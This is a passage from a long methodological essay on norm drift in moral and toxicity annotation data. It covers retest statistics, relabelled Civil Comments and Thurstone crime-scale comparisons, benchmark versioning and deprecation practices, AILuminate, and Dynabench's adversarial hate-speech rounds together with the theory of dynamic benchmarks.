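Suppose a team brings back its annotators after five years, and 17% of their answers differ from the old ones. In a retest a few days apart, 12% differ. Subtracting the second figure from the first puts real change at 5%, but that is slightly too low, because noise also hides some real changes when people who have changed their minds give their old answer by mistake.

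Let $e$ be the retest flip rate, $p$ the flip rate over the long gap, and $c$ the share of judgments that have truly changed. Assume that there are two possible answers, that slips are equally likely in both directions, and that they are independent of one another and of the real changes. An unchanged judgment then shows up as a flip with probability $e$, and a changed one with probability $1-e$, so

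$$p = (1-c)\,e + c\,(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{p-e}{1-2e}.$$

With $e = 0.12$ and $p = 0.17$, $c$ is $0.05/0.76$, or about 6.6%. Among 1,000 judgments, 66 have truly changed, and 58 of these show up as flips. Of the 934 unchanged judgments, 112 also flip. A team that replaced every flipped label would therefore be responding to noise about two thirds of the time.

The estimate also has a wide margin of error. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends that teams report confidence intervals with their agreement figures, and here the interval matters more than the estimate. If the team knows $e$ exactly and has $n$ independent pairs of old and new answers, the 95% margin is roughly

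$$\frac{1.96\,\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{1-2e}.$$

For 500 items with one pair of answers each, that is about 4 points either way, so the true share could be anything from 2% to 11%. Over five years, that range covers both very slow and quite rapid change. In practice, the team also has to estimate $e$, which widens the margin further:

| Pairs of answers | Margin if $e$ is known | Margin if $e$ comes from a separate retest of the same size |
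|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.3 points | ±5.4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. Noisier items also need more answers. At the 25.6% flip rate for disputed offensive texts, detecting the same 6.6% of real change with the same precision would take about three and a half times as many answers as at a 12% flip rate. Close calls are among the noisiest items, so a team that wants to measure change in them needs many more judgments.

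The assumptions behind the formula can fail too. If annotators remember their answers in the retest, the measured $e$ will be too low. If the true $e is 15% but the retest measures 12%, the formula gives 6.6% instead of 2.9%. Noise may also grow with the gap even when no norms are involved. *Consistency is Key* cites an experiment in which people marked which words correspond in two languages, and their agreement with their earlier work fell steadily over one week, two weeks and a month. Presumably they were forgetting their own conventions, and moral annotators could do the same. Running the retest at two gaps, say one week and two months, would show whether the flip rate is still rising.

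Slips aren't always independent either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels in a regular way, with a similar sequence starting one step earlier or later. When one shift in interpretation changes a whole series of labels, 500 answers contain less information than 500 independent ones, and the margins in the table are too narrow.

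The annotators of most old datasets can no longer be traced, so the team has to compare one group of annotators with another. Noise then has the opposite effect and makes a change in opinion look slightly smaller. With a 12% flip rate, an answer differs from the person's real view about 6.4% of the time, and a true swing of 10 points in the share who say "wrong" appears as 8.7 points. The team doesn't need to subtract anything, but it should compare shares, not majorities. If 60% of a population thinks an act is wrong, two separate panels of three people will reach opposite majority verdicts 46% of the time, even with no change of opinion. Panels of 51 would still do so about 13% of the time.

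The data file should therefore keep both the old and new answers, with counts and dates. Suppose 31 of 50 people called an act wrong in 2020 and 22 of 50 did in 2026. The majority has reversed, but the 18-point drop is just within the margin of error of about 19 points. If the team overwrote the old label with the new majority, users would see a clear reversal and could not tell how uncertain it was.

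### Three sets of labels for the same comments

Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments from news sites, seems well suited to measuring change because different groups have labelled some of its comments for toxicity at different times. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compares three sets of labels, which it calls the 2017, 2022 and 2023 datasets.

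| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Crowd workers | An LGBTQ group, an African American group and a US control group | Ten people with experience of labelling subjective data |
| Comments | About 2 million | 25,500 of these | 50 drawn from the other two sets |
| Labels per comment | Usually up to 10 | 5 from each group | 10 |

The 2023 annotators also had to explain their verdicts and say whether a comment would make them leave the discussion, which may have made them read more carefully.

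Dutta and colleagues used a score that adjusts the agreement between two groups for the agreement within each. A value of 1 means the groups agree with each other about as well as their own members do. The three groups from 2022 scored between 0.80 and 0.84 with one another, while the 2017 crowd scored only 0.65 with the 2022 control group. Norm drift over those five years is probably not the main cause of the lower score, because it should also have left the experts from 2023 closer to the 2022 control group than to the 2017 crowd. The experts were instead closer to the 2017 crowd (0.73 and 0.85 for two subgroups) than to the control group (0.19 and 0.42).

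Dutta and colleagues conclude that the annotators' background mattered more than the date. They may be right, but these data can't establish it, because the type of annotator changed every time the date did. Norms could have shifted a good deal between 2017 and 2023, and the change of annotators could have hidden the shift. The experts also judged only 50 comments, which the team had picked to cover different levels of disagreement.

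A team could afford a cleaner comparison by taking 500 of the 25,500 shared comments, recruiting a new control group the way the 2022 one was recruited, and asking the same question. The annotators would be different people from the same kind of pool.

Even precise dates wouldn't make a comparison reliable if working conditions also changed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compares labels that several annotators gave the same tweets at recorded times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.98 for tweets that everyone labelled within a minute of each other, and about 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Opinions about tweets don't change that much overnight. The longest gaps came in the later batches, and the researchers suggest that academic pressure had led annotators to spread out their work.

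### Repeating a study after 70 years

No team appears to have relabelled a moral or toxicity dataset for AI after several years using the same wording and type of annotator. No one seems to have done this for preference pairs either, though companies keep much of that data private and could have relabelled it without publishing the results.

The closest precedent is a study published in 1927 and repeated about 70 years later. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to compare 19 offences two at a time and say which was more serious. He turned the 171 comparisons into a scale of seriousness. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave 260 college students the same pairs and the same sheet of definitions. Vagrancy was still the least serious offence, but homicide had replaced rape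 as the most serious, and bootlegging and seduction had both dropped.

Stone calls the similarity between the two scales remarkable, but their correlation of 0.51 seems weak support for that. With only 19 offences, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.78, so the result is compatible with almost no stability or a lot of it. Random errors by individual students should largely cancel out in groups of this size, so much of the difference between the scales is probably real. Some of that difference may have causes other than norm drift. Stone matched the size and type of Thurstone's sample as closely as he could, but his students went to different colleges, and bootlegging no longer meant what it had during Prohibition.

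The method also cannot detect a change that affects every offence equally, because comparing offences shows only which of two is worse. If students in the 1990s had thought every offence on the list far more serious than students in the 1920s did, and by the same amount, the two scales would be identical. Preference pairs have the same limitation, since people might come to find both answers unacceptable and still prefer the same one. A team that repeats preference pairs should therefore also ask whether each answer is acceptable at all, starting in the first round so that it can compare later results with the first.

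## Version numbers, expiry dates and retirement

A team that has collected new labels has to publish them so that users can tell which answer key produced a given score. If it overwrites the old file, two people can report results on what looks like the same benchmark but were scored against different answer keys. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of a well-known table of flower measurements. Copies in circulation have different entries for some flowers, and without version numbers researchers may use them interchangeably.

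### Identifiers, change logs and numbers

A versioned benchmark needs a permanent identifier, a change log and a published rule for its version numbers. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) recommend that the identifier be a DOI, the kind of permanent code that publishers give to journal articles. They also want the version to appear next to the benchmark's name at every mention. If a report doesn't give the version, they suggest inferring it from the test date, since a model tested before the new version came out presumably took the old one. A model tested afterwards could have taken either, because some testers will go on using an old copy for months.

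A DOI leads to a record of the dataset, but it can't prove that a given copy matches that record. In *RealVuln*, a benchmark for tools that search code for security flaws, Pellew and Raza (2026) add a hash, a short string computed from the contents of files. The hash covers the answer key, the code to be searched and the prompt given to language models. Changing a single label changes the hash, and the release then gets a new version tag. Pellew and Raza tie every score to a named version and keep old results on display beside new ones. Moral benchmarks should also include the prompt in the hash, since its wording made such a difference in the tests by Galarnyk and colleagues. The owner of a hidden test could also publish its hash, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the answers.

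The change log gives details that the version number can't. *Healthsheet* asks creators why they made the new version and whether they removed anything, and if so, why. For a moral benchmark, each entry should also list the items whose labels changed, so that users can look up the old and new answers in the data file. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, puts clarifications in the change log. It puts revised labels in a new release, separate from the frozen one, so that anyone can rerun the old test exactly as it was.

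Many data teams borrow semantic versioning from software, where a version such as 2.3.1 consists of a major, a minor and a patch number. A change in the major number means that the update may break existing programs. Data teams don't agree on what the numbers mean for data. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) adapts the software rule closely, *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) has its own rule for a set of mathematical problems from wireless engineering, and *Younger* (2024) has another for a collection of neural-network designs.

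| | Minor number rises for | Patch number rises for |
|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Data Curation* | New fields or texts that old programs can still handle | Corrected errors |
| *WirelessMathBench-XL* | A new round of annotation | Corrections |
| *Younger* | A significant change in the dataset's statistics | Revised entries |

### Numbering a reversed judgment

In the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 60 majority judgments have reversed, and the team relabels only those 60. Version 1.0.0 would become 1.0.1 under the first rule in the table, because the format is the same and only some values have changed. It would become 1.1.0 under the second rule, and the result under the third depends on whether 60 new labels count as a significant change. None of the rules would clearly require version 2.0.0, even though a model that scored 100% on the old key now scores 94%. Anyone who saw "1.0.1"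 would reasonably assume that old scores still hold.

A moral benchmark is better served by a rule based on what happens to the scores:

| Change | Example | New version | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | The file says "acceptable", but 45 of 50 annotators answered "wrong" | 1.0.1 | Were never right; recompute them |
| Added items | 200 scenarios on a new subject | 1.1.0 | Still hold for the old items |
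| Changed judgment or definition | The majority has reversed on 60 items, or the question now asks about offence and not wrongness | 2.0.0 | Still measure agreement with the older judgments |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse in practice, because in both cases somebody edits a label. In the first, the file recorded the annotators' answers incorrectly, so the old label never matched the majority view and every score that used it was slightly wrong. In the last, the label correctly recorded the majority in 2020, but the majority has since changed. A model's score against that label is still a good measure of how well the model matched people in 2020, so the team should leave both the score and the old key in place. Logging a reversal as a "fixed label" would also destroy evidence of norm drift, which is already scarce.

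The team should decide in advance what counts as a reversal, since close majorities can flip by chance. One reasonable rule is to assign a label only if the split would be unlikely in an evenly divided population. With 50 annotators, at least 33 must agree to meet the usual 5% level. An item that went from 31 of 50 calling it wrong to 22 of 50 would fall short in both rounds. Marking it as disputed and leaving it out of the score would be more honest than reversing its label.

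### Comparing scores across versions

People who object usually say new versions make progress impossible to follow. Companies have a further reason to object, because a revised benchmark can interrupt a leaderboard and undermine their earlier claims, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out.

An overlap run, in which the team tests at least one old model on both versions of a benchmark, largely solves the problem of comparing scores across versions. Suppose model A scores 90 on version 1 and 84 on version 2, and a newer model B scores 86 on version 2. Without A's second score, B would look 4 points worse than A, when it is actually 2 points better on the same test.

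It's also worth breaking the scores down by type of item. In this invented example, version 2 has the 1,000 old items, 60 of them relabelled, plus 200 new ones:

| Items | A, version 1 | A, version 2 | B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 anchor items | 850 right | 850 right | 850 right |
| 60 relabelled items | 50 right | 10 right | 30 right |
| 200 new items | not included | 148 right | 152 right |
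| Total | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,008 of 1,200 (84%) | 1,032 of 1,200 (86%) |

Relabelling alone lowers A's score on the old items from 90% to 86%, and the harder new items account for the other two points of its drop. B is no better than A on the anchor items. It scores higher overall mainly because it gives the current verdict on 30 of the relabelled items, compared with 10 for A. On version 1, B would have given 880 right answers and scored 88%, so it would have ranked below A under the old key.

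A's drop of 6 points can't be used to convert other models' scores between versions, because the relabelling affects each model differently. Adding 6 to B's score on version 2 would give it 92 on version 1, when it would really have scored 88. A model that already matched current judgments throughout would score higher after the relabelling. An overlap run with several models shows how much the effect varies, but the safest comparison is always between scores on the same version.

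A gain of 2 points may also be chance. If exactly one of the two models is right on $d$ of the $n$ items, and the newer model has $g$ more right answers in total, the 95% margin on the gain is roughly

$$\frac{1.96\,\sqrt{d - g^2/n}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is 1,200 and $g$ is 24. If the models differ on 60 items, the margin is about 1.3 points and the gain is probably real. If they differ on 200, the margin is about 2.3 points and B may not be better. The team therefore needs each model's answer to every item as well as the totals.

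Saved answers also let the team rescore an old model on relabelled items by comparing its old answers with the new key. The team needs the model itself only for new items, but the version it tested may no longer be available, because companies withdraw old models and services such as Perspective API have changed without a new version number. Anyone who tests a model should therefore save every answer.

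### Expiry dates and who keeps them

A version number records what changed, but users also need an expiry date to know when to stop trusting a version that nobody has changed. Li and colleagues interviewed five safety-benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updates his benchmark, and he estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes. He does this because of data leakage rather than norm drift. He considers a prompt valid only until he shares it, since model developers will soon collect it as training data, so he treats building benchmarks as a recurring cost.

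The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the time and money it would take and how little they stood to gain. One had meant to maintain a benchmark but, after putting it online and presenting it at a conference, never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who works on mental health, needed new data that was hard to get. His original labels had already required several training sessions and rounds of annotation with clinical experts, whose schedules were difficult to coordinate, and collecting new data would mean repeating much of that work.

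The developers in industry kept their companies' internal tests current, using logs, user feedback and attempts to make the models misbehave. They didn't use published benchmarks for these evaluations. If that is common, the tests that outsiders can inspect are also the least maintained.

A public commitment can help a little by telling users how long a benchmark will be maintained. *WirelessMathBench-XL* promises at least three years of upkeep from October 2025, with at least one minor version a year and a new check for leaked items at every major version. Unlike mathematical answers, moral answers can change with public opinion, so a moral benchmark also needs a second date for its answers.

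That second date can be based on the estimated rate of norm drift, like the time window for a single label. If a public benchmark's items leak within a year, it will probably be useless before that date, so its owner can base the expiry date on leakage alone. A benchmark with hidden items avoids that limit and may stay in use for a decade, with old labels that outsiders can't see. Owners of hidden tests therefore have more reason than others to date their labels and collect them again.

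When a benchmark reaches its expiry date, the team should check it rather than withdraw it automatically. They could collect new judgments for a random sample of anchor items, extend the date if few of the judgments have changed, and otherwise prepare a new major version. The team should budget for this check from the start, because most of the developers in the interviews found no reason to return to their benchmarks later.

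### AILuminate and official guidance

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, contains prompts that might lead a chatbot to give harmful answers in 12 categories, including hate, privacy and violent crimes. Specialised models judge whether each answer violates written guidelines. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. MLCommons raised the version number from 1.0 to 1.1 in February 2025, when it added French (MLCommons, 2025). This fits the rule for added items, since the English prompts didn't need new answers.

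The organisation is now building a system to replace prompts continuously. MLCommons (2026) describes how it will retire a prompt and substitute one from a reserve when measurements show that the prompt no longer distinguishes between AI systems, or that nearly all systems pass it. After every replacement, MLCommons will check whether each hazard category still has enough prompts and whether the mix of difficulty and language is still balanced, and it will order new prompts to fill any gaps. Every prompt will carry a record of who wrote it, when, by what method and why it is in the test. The description includes no rule for when a replacement changes the version number, which matters a good deal if prompts change throughout the year.

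MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating the quality of benchmarks, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. MLCommons reports that its own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, but expects it to degrade over time.

The measurements for retiring prompts come from item response theory, which examiners also use for school and medical tests. In a common form of the theory, the probability that a system with overall ability $\theta$ passes item $i$ is

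$$P_i(\theta) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

where $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. An item that every system passes has a very low $b_i$ and tells testers little, so they can drop it.

Norm drift is harder to catch this way. Suppose the strongest models give the current verdict on a reversed item and the weaker ones give the old verdict. The strong models then fail an item that the weak ones pass, and $a_i$ turns negative, which warns the testers. But if all the models learned from old data, they all give the old verdict and pass. The testers would then replace the item because it looks easy, without ever learning that the norm had changed.

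AILuminate's verdicts come from its guidelines and the models that apply them, so new prompts alone can't bring the standard up to date. MLCommons plans to send difficult cases to qualified human reviewers and to report how much of the prompt set they have validated. That figure would be more useful if it came with the age of each review, since otherwise a prompt validated six years ago would count as much as one validated last month.

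Official guidance says more about running benchmarks than about maintaining them. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft has three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks to fit a goal, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It doesn't mention version numbers or retirement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft asks evaluators to document what each benchmark measures, and names comparability across models as a principle. Testers can hardly meet that principle without recording the benchmark's version, since models tested on different versions haven't been given the same test.

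The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own tests and how to interpret the results. The owner of a moral benchmark therefore still has to decide how to version it and when to withdraw it.

### Grounds for retirement

*Deprecating Benchmarks* is the most direct attempt to say when a benchmark should go. Deprecation there means that people should stop using the benchmark, or part of it, to evaluate current and future models. San Joaquin and colleagues build on Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, who in 2022 proposed a framework for deprecating datasets, with standard reports and a central repository of deprecated datasets. The 2025 paper adds criteria specific to benchmarks and the option of withdrawing only a part. It lists seven grounds:

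| Ground | Meaning | Usual response in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the ceiling | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items | Partial: remove leaked items |
| Statistical bias | Some answers are far too common | Partial: rebalance the items |
| Annotation errors | Many labels are wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is solved | Full |
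| Invalidated assumptions | The test no longer resembles real use | Full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of a task or its labels has changed | None specified |

The paper sets no thresholds. Its authors expect others to add grounds to the list, which they compare to case law, where precedents build up over time. For annotation errors, they mention MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. An audit found errors in about 6.5% of the questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so it would make more sense to withdraw the virology questions than the whole test.

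Semantic drift is the most important ground for deprecating moral benchmarks, and the least developed. The description groups changes in language, context and social conventions, although they need different repairs, and there is no advice on whether drift calls for partial or full deprecation. For the benchmark with 60 reversed judgments, partial deprecation seems right: the team withdraws the old labels for those items and keeps the other 940. Full deprecation would make sense if annotators no longer understood the question as people once did, or if so many items had changed that the rest no longer covered the subject.

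The procedure has three stages. During assessment, the benchmark's developers regularly review scores, published criticism and user feedback to decide which parts are still valid. They then write a report giving their reasons and evidence, a timetable, any replacement, and instructions for interpreting old results. The report should also say who may still use the old version, for example to study the history of benchmarks. Moral benchmarks especially need that exception, because researchers can't measure norm drift without the old items and labels. Finally, the developers announce the decision where they first published the benchmark, mark it clearly in catalogues and write directly to important users.

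San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the report with a mock deprecation of SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The flaws in their example are real. OpenAI's reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of the samples they examined, often because the tests could reject valid solutions. The mock report gives users six months to switch to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had released in August 2024. But in February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, after an audit that The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A report that names a replacement should probably give the replacement an expiry date too.

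Some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer who can retire them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group has run out of money and doesn't reply, so after a waiting period a government safety institute puts the benchmark on a public list of deprecated tests. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office could keep such a list and require companies to update their documentation when a test is added. This power is riskier with moral benchmarks, because an agency could retire a test whose answers it dislikes and claim semantic drift as the reason. The paper calls for verifiable reasons and a right of appeal. The obvious evidence to require would be published counts from a new round of labelling.

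### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

A team that finds offensive labels in an image collection can withdraw all or part of it. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew all of 80 Million Tiny Images, which they had gathered by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels. The researchers decided that the pictures were too small and too numerous to check by eye, and they asked people to delete their copies. The team behind ImageNet, another large collection, instead reviewed 2,832 categories of people and marked 1,593 of them for removal as offensive or sensitive.

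Neither case is clear evidence of norm drift, since the slurs were already slurs when the researchers collected the pictures. The main change was that someone checked the labels. A regular review could have found the slurs years earlier, without a new survey of opinion.

A withdrawal notice also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. CIFAR-10, a popular test set made from Tiny Images, remained in use after Tiny Images was withdrawn. Its ten categories are animals and vehicles, so it didn't inherit the slurs, but many of its users may not know where the pictures came from. Researchers often keep using deprecated datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*. A central repository can show a dataset's status and list a contact, but this only helps people who go back and check.

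Old labels also survive inside larger collections. When Wang and colleagues combined 13 public sources for MaliciousSkillBench, they found 34 items labeled malicious in one source and harmless in another. They left all 34 out of the main test rather than decide which label was right. Someone who merges moral datasets could find a 2020 label and a 2027 label for the same scenario and face the same choice. If each copied item carried its source and version number, they could tell that the judgment had changed between two rounds and would not mistake the newer label for a careless annotation.

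## Dynabench and other tests that keep changing

Some teams plan from the start to keep adding items to a benchmark, and they look for items that current models get wrong. The best-known platform for this is Dynabench, the source of one of the hate-speech datasets in *Hatevolution*. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues explain in *Dynabench* (2021) that they built it because models were reaching top scores on new benchmarks within a year or a few years, yet still failed on simple examples.

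A test that keeps changing gets new text, so it should stay hard for longer. Whether it also keeps up with moral opinion depends on who decides the right answer to each new item and what happens to the old items.

### How a round works

In dynamic adversarial collection, people gather test items in rounds by looking for inputs that fool the current model. A writer on Dynabench's hate-speech task types a statement and labels it "hateful" or "not hateful". The model classifies the statement at once, so the writer can see whether it was fooled and try again. If the model disagrees with the writer's label, other people check the label, because the writer may have chosen the wrong one. At the end of the round, the team trains a new model on the earlier data plus the new items, and the writers try to fool the new model. According to Meta AI's *Dynabench*, a new round can begin once better models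 correctly classify most or all of the items that fooled earlier models.

The platform's main statistic is the validated model error rate:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirmed}}{\text{all items collected}}$$

If writers enter 1,000 items, the model disagrees with their label on 300, and checkers confirm that the model was wrong on 240 of those, the confirmed error rate is 24%. Kiela and colleagues reported rates of 33% to 35% for three language tasks and 44% for hate speech. They warned against comparing tasks because the models and the writers' interfaces differed.

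Comparing rounds of one task is safer, but the error rate still depends on the writers. It falls when the model improves and also when writers run out of ideas. Because writers look for failures, an error rate of 30% doesn't mean that the model gets 30% of ordinary posts wrong.

### Who runs Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, and MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, later took it over. MLCommons gives 2018 as the launch year. Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code page now directs visitors to MLCommons.

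*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dynabench had 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection, 5,595 crowd workers and 559,229 items in its early years. It also reports 436,922 checks, so more than a fifth of the items can't have been checked.

Later projects have used Dynabench mainly to host rankings. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, took entries through the platform, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, used Dynabench to connect participants with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a leaderboard it built with MLCommons.

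It's unclear whether anyone still collects adversarial rounds on Dynabench in 2026. In January, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still described Dynabench as the basis of a working group's research, but one of the group's goals was to find a sustainable source of funding. In September, the benchmark menu on MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, didn't list Dynabench. That isn't strong evidence that the platform has closed, since the menu lists tests and Dynabench hosts them.

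### Four rounds of hate speech

The Dynabench project closest to moral judgment ran from September 2020 to January 2021. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired and trained 20 annotators, who wrote and labelled 41,255 entries in four rounds. About 54% of the entries were hateful. Around 15,000 were perturbations, which change an earlier entry just enough to reverse its label. For example, an annotator could make an attack on black people non-hateful by aiming it at the local council instead.

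The models were all versions of RoBERTa with about 125 million parameters. They are much smaller than current models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The team trained the first model on 11 earlier datasets containing 468,928 texts in total, and added new data after each round.

| Round | Entries | Writers' task | Error rate | On hateful entries | On harmless entries |
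|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | Fool the model in any way | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | Try known weak spots, such as misspellings and rhetorical questions | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | Take ideas from real hateful posts | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | Do the same for an assigned target group | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

Vidgen and colleagues' text swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries, but only the assignment shown here fits the totals. The overall error rate halved, though errors on hateful entries rose again in round 3, when writers turned to real posts and subtler forms of hate. The team thinks the rates understate the models' progress, because the writers were also getting better at fooling the models.

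The models also improved on HateCheck, an outside test with 3,728 short statements that test for 29 specific strengths and weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth, compared with 77% for Perspective API. But the tricks given to writers in round 2 target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so HateCheck isn't a fully independent test. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that the gain didn't carry over to dated Reddit posts.

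Most of the improvement came before the last retraining. Adding the round 2 data raised the average F1 by 11 to 14 points on the test sets from rounds 2, 3 and 4. Adding the round 3 data changed the average by about one point, raising it on three of the four test sets and lowering it on the other. This change is no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

### Old labels in a new model

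The final model also learned much less from recent judgments than the word "dynamic" suggests. The team tuned how many times each round's data went into training, and settled on five copies of round 1, a hundred of round 2 and one of round 3. If all the earlier data and 80% of each round went into training, the mix was roughly this:

| Source | Copies | Share of the final model's training examples |
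|---|---|---|
| 11 earlier datasets | 1 | 35% |
| Round 1 | 5 | 3% |
| Round 2 | 100 | 61% |
| Round 3 | 1 | 0.6% |

About a third of the examples had labels that other teams had collected years before under their own definitions, and less than 1% came from the newest round. The team had tested this choice, trying up to 200 copies of round 3 and finding that one copy gave the best result on its tuning data. But the mix that scores best on the tuning data need not be the one with the most current judgments.

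Annotators had to label the new entries by set rules rather than by their own opinions. They applied a 2012 definition of hate speech, "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", and a rule that attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals didn't count. If the public came to regard insults against men as hateful, annotators who followed the rule would still mark them as harmless in later rounds. Checkers could mark a label as correct or incorrect, or flag an entry as unrealistic or as having the wrong type or target of hate. They had no option to record that they disagreed with a label that followed the guidelines.

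The team updated the guidelines after each round when annotators needed more detail. Thrush and colleagues let any task owner on Dynabench change the instructions at any time. This makes it easier to improve a task, but a shift between rounds could then come from new instructions. The annotators' own views also would not have been a good guide to the public's, since none of them was over 39.

Annotators also agreed less as the entries became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.82 for the original entries in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Entries that a good model misclassifies are often borderline, so labels from later rounds may go out of date sooner than those from earlier ones.

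### When more rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, show mathematically that even when a test keeps finding a model's mistakes, the guaranteed improvement in later models can stop after three rounds.

In this setting, developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data they are given. Annotators then find exactly the items that the model gets wrong. The next round's data contains equal parts of the original data and the errors of every earlier model. The final prediction is the majority vote of the models.

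With a perfect training method, three models are enough for their majority vote to always be correct. Each new model gets right every example that an earlier one got wrong, so no two models make the same mistake.

Real training methods leave some errors, but three rounds still help a good deal. Suppose the original data is representative and the first model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of it. Those errors make up half of the second model's data. Even if all of the second model's mistakes fall in that half, it repeats at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the first model's errors, so both models are wrong on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of all items. For the third model, the same reasoning gives an overlap of at most $3\varepsilon^2$ with the first and $6\varepsilon^2$ with the second. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, so

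$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2.$$

If each model can be wrong on 1% of its data, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of all items.

Further rounds don't guarantee much more, because each set of old errors becomes a smaller part of the data. The 20th model trains on the original data and the errors of 19 earlier models, in 20 equal parts. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, that model could get one entire part wrong and still meet its target, so it may repeat every mistake that the annotators found in some earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of them, there are cases in which the vote stays wrong on at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ of items.

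A more complicated design reduces the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. The team runs three rounds, combines the three models into one, has annotators attack the combined model, and does all of this three times. This takes nine rounds of model building, and the error also has a lower bound, $\varepsilon^3/2$.

The proof concerns the worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations on existing datasets, 100 with CIFAR-10's pictures and 50 with SNLI's sentence pairs. The simulations gave more weight to items the latest model got wrong instead of having people write new ones. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets, although the researchers had chosen the data so that a perfect score was possible. Results in the hate-speech project levelled off in a similar way, but it had only four rounds and used single models instead of a vote, so it can't confirm the theory.

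### What the theory assumes about labels

Some of the assumptions are generous, since real annotators don't find every error and real developers have limited data. Shirali and colleagues point out that this strengthens their negative results, because progress can stall even when everyone does their job perfectly.

Another assumption matters more for moral tests, namely that every item has one true label that stays the same in all rounds. Norm drift violates this assumption. If annotators in 2021 and 2027 label two nearly identical jokes differently, a model can match both labels only by telling the jokes apart on some irrelevant detail.

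The theory comes closest to this in its treatment of label noise. Suppose a share $\delta$ of items, larger than $\varepsilon$, have random labels. No model can do well on those items, so they keep turning up among the errors and the benchmark keeps adding them. Shirali and colleagues prove that they soon make up a substantial part of the data, even if they were rare at first. Models trained on that data may do badly on ordinary items.

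Outdated labels are systematic, so a model could learn them if all the data came from the same period. But when a dataset mixes old and new judgments of similar items, the contradictions would probably have much the same effect as noise. A team could check whether the items that successive models keep getting wrong come disproportionately from early rounds. If they do, the team should ask people to judge those items again before concluding that the models are wrong.

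### Objections to adversarial test sets

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised the best-known objection to adversarial collection in 2021. As Shirali and colleagues summarise it, the method fills a test with peculiar examples that fool models and crowds out easier cases that a model also needs to get right. The test becomes less varied, and its scores become a worse measure of performance in ordinary use.

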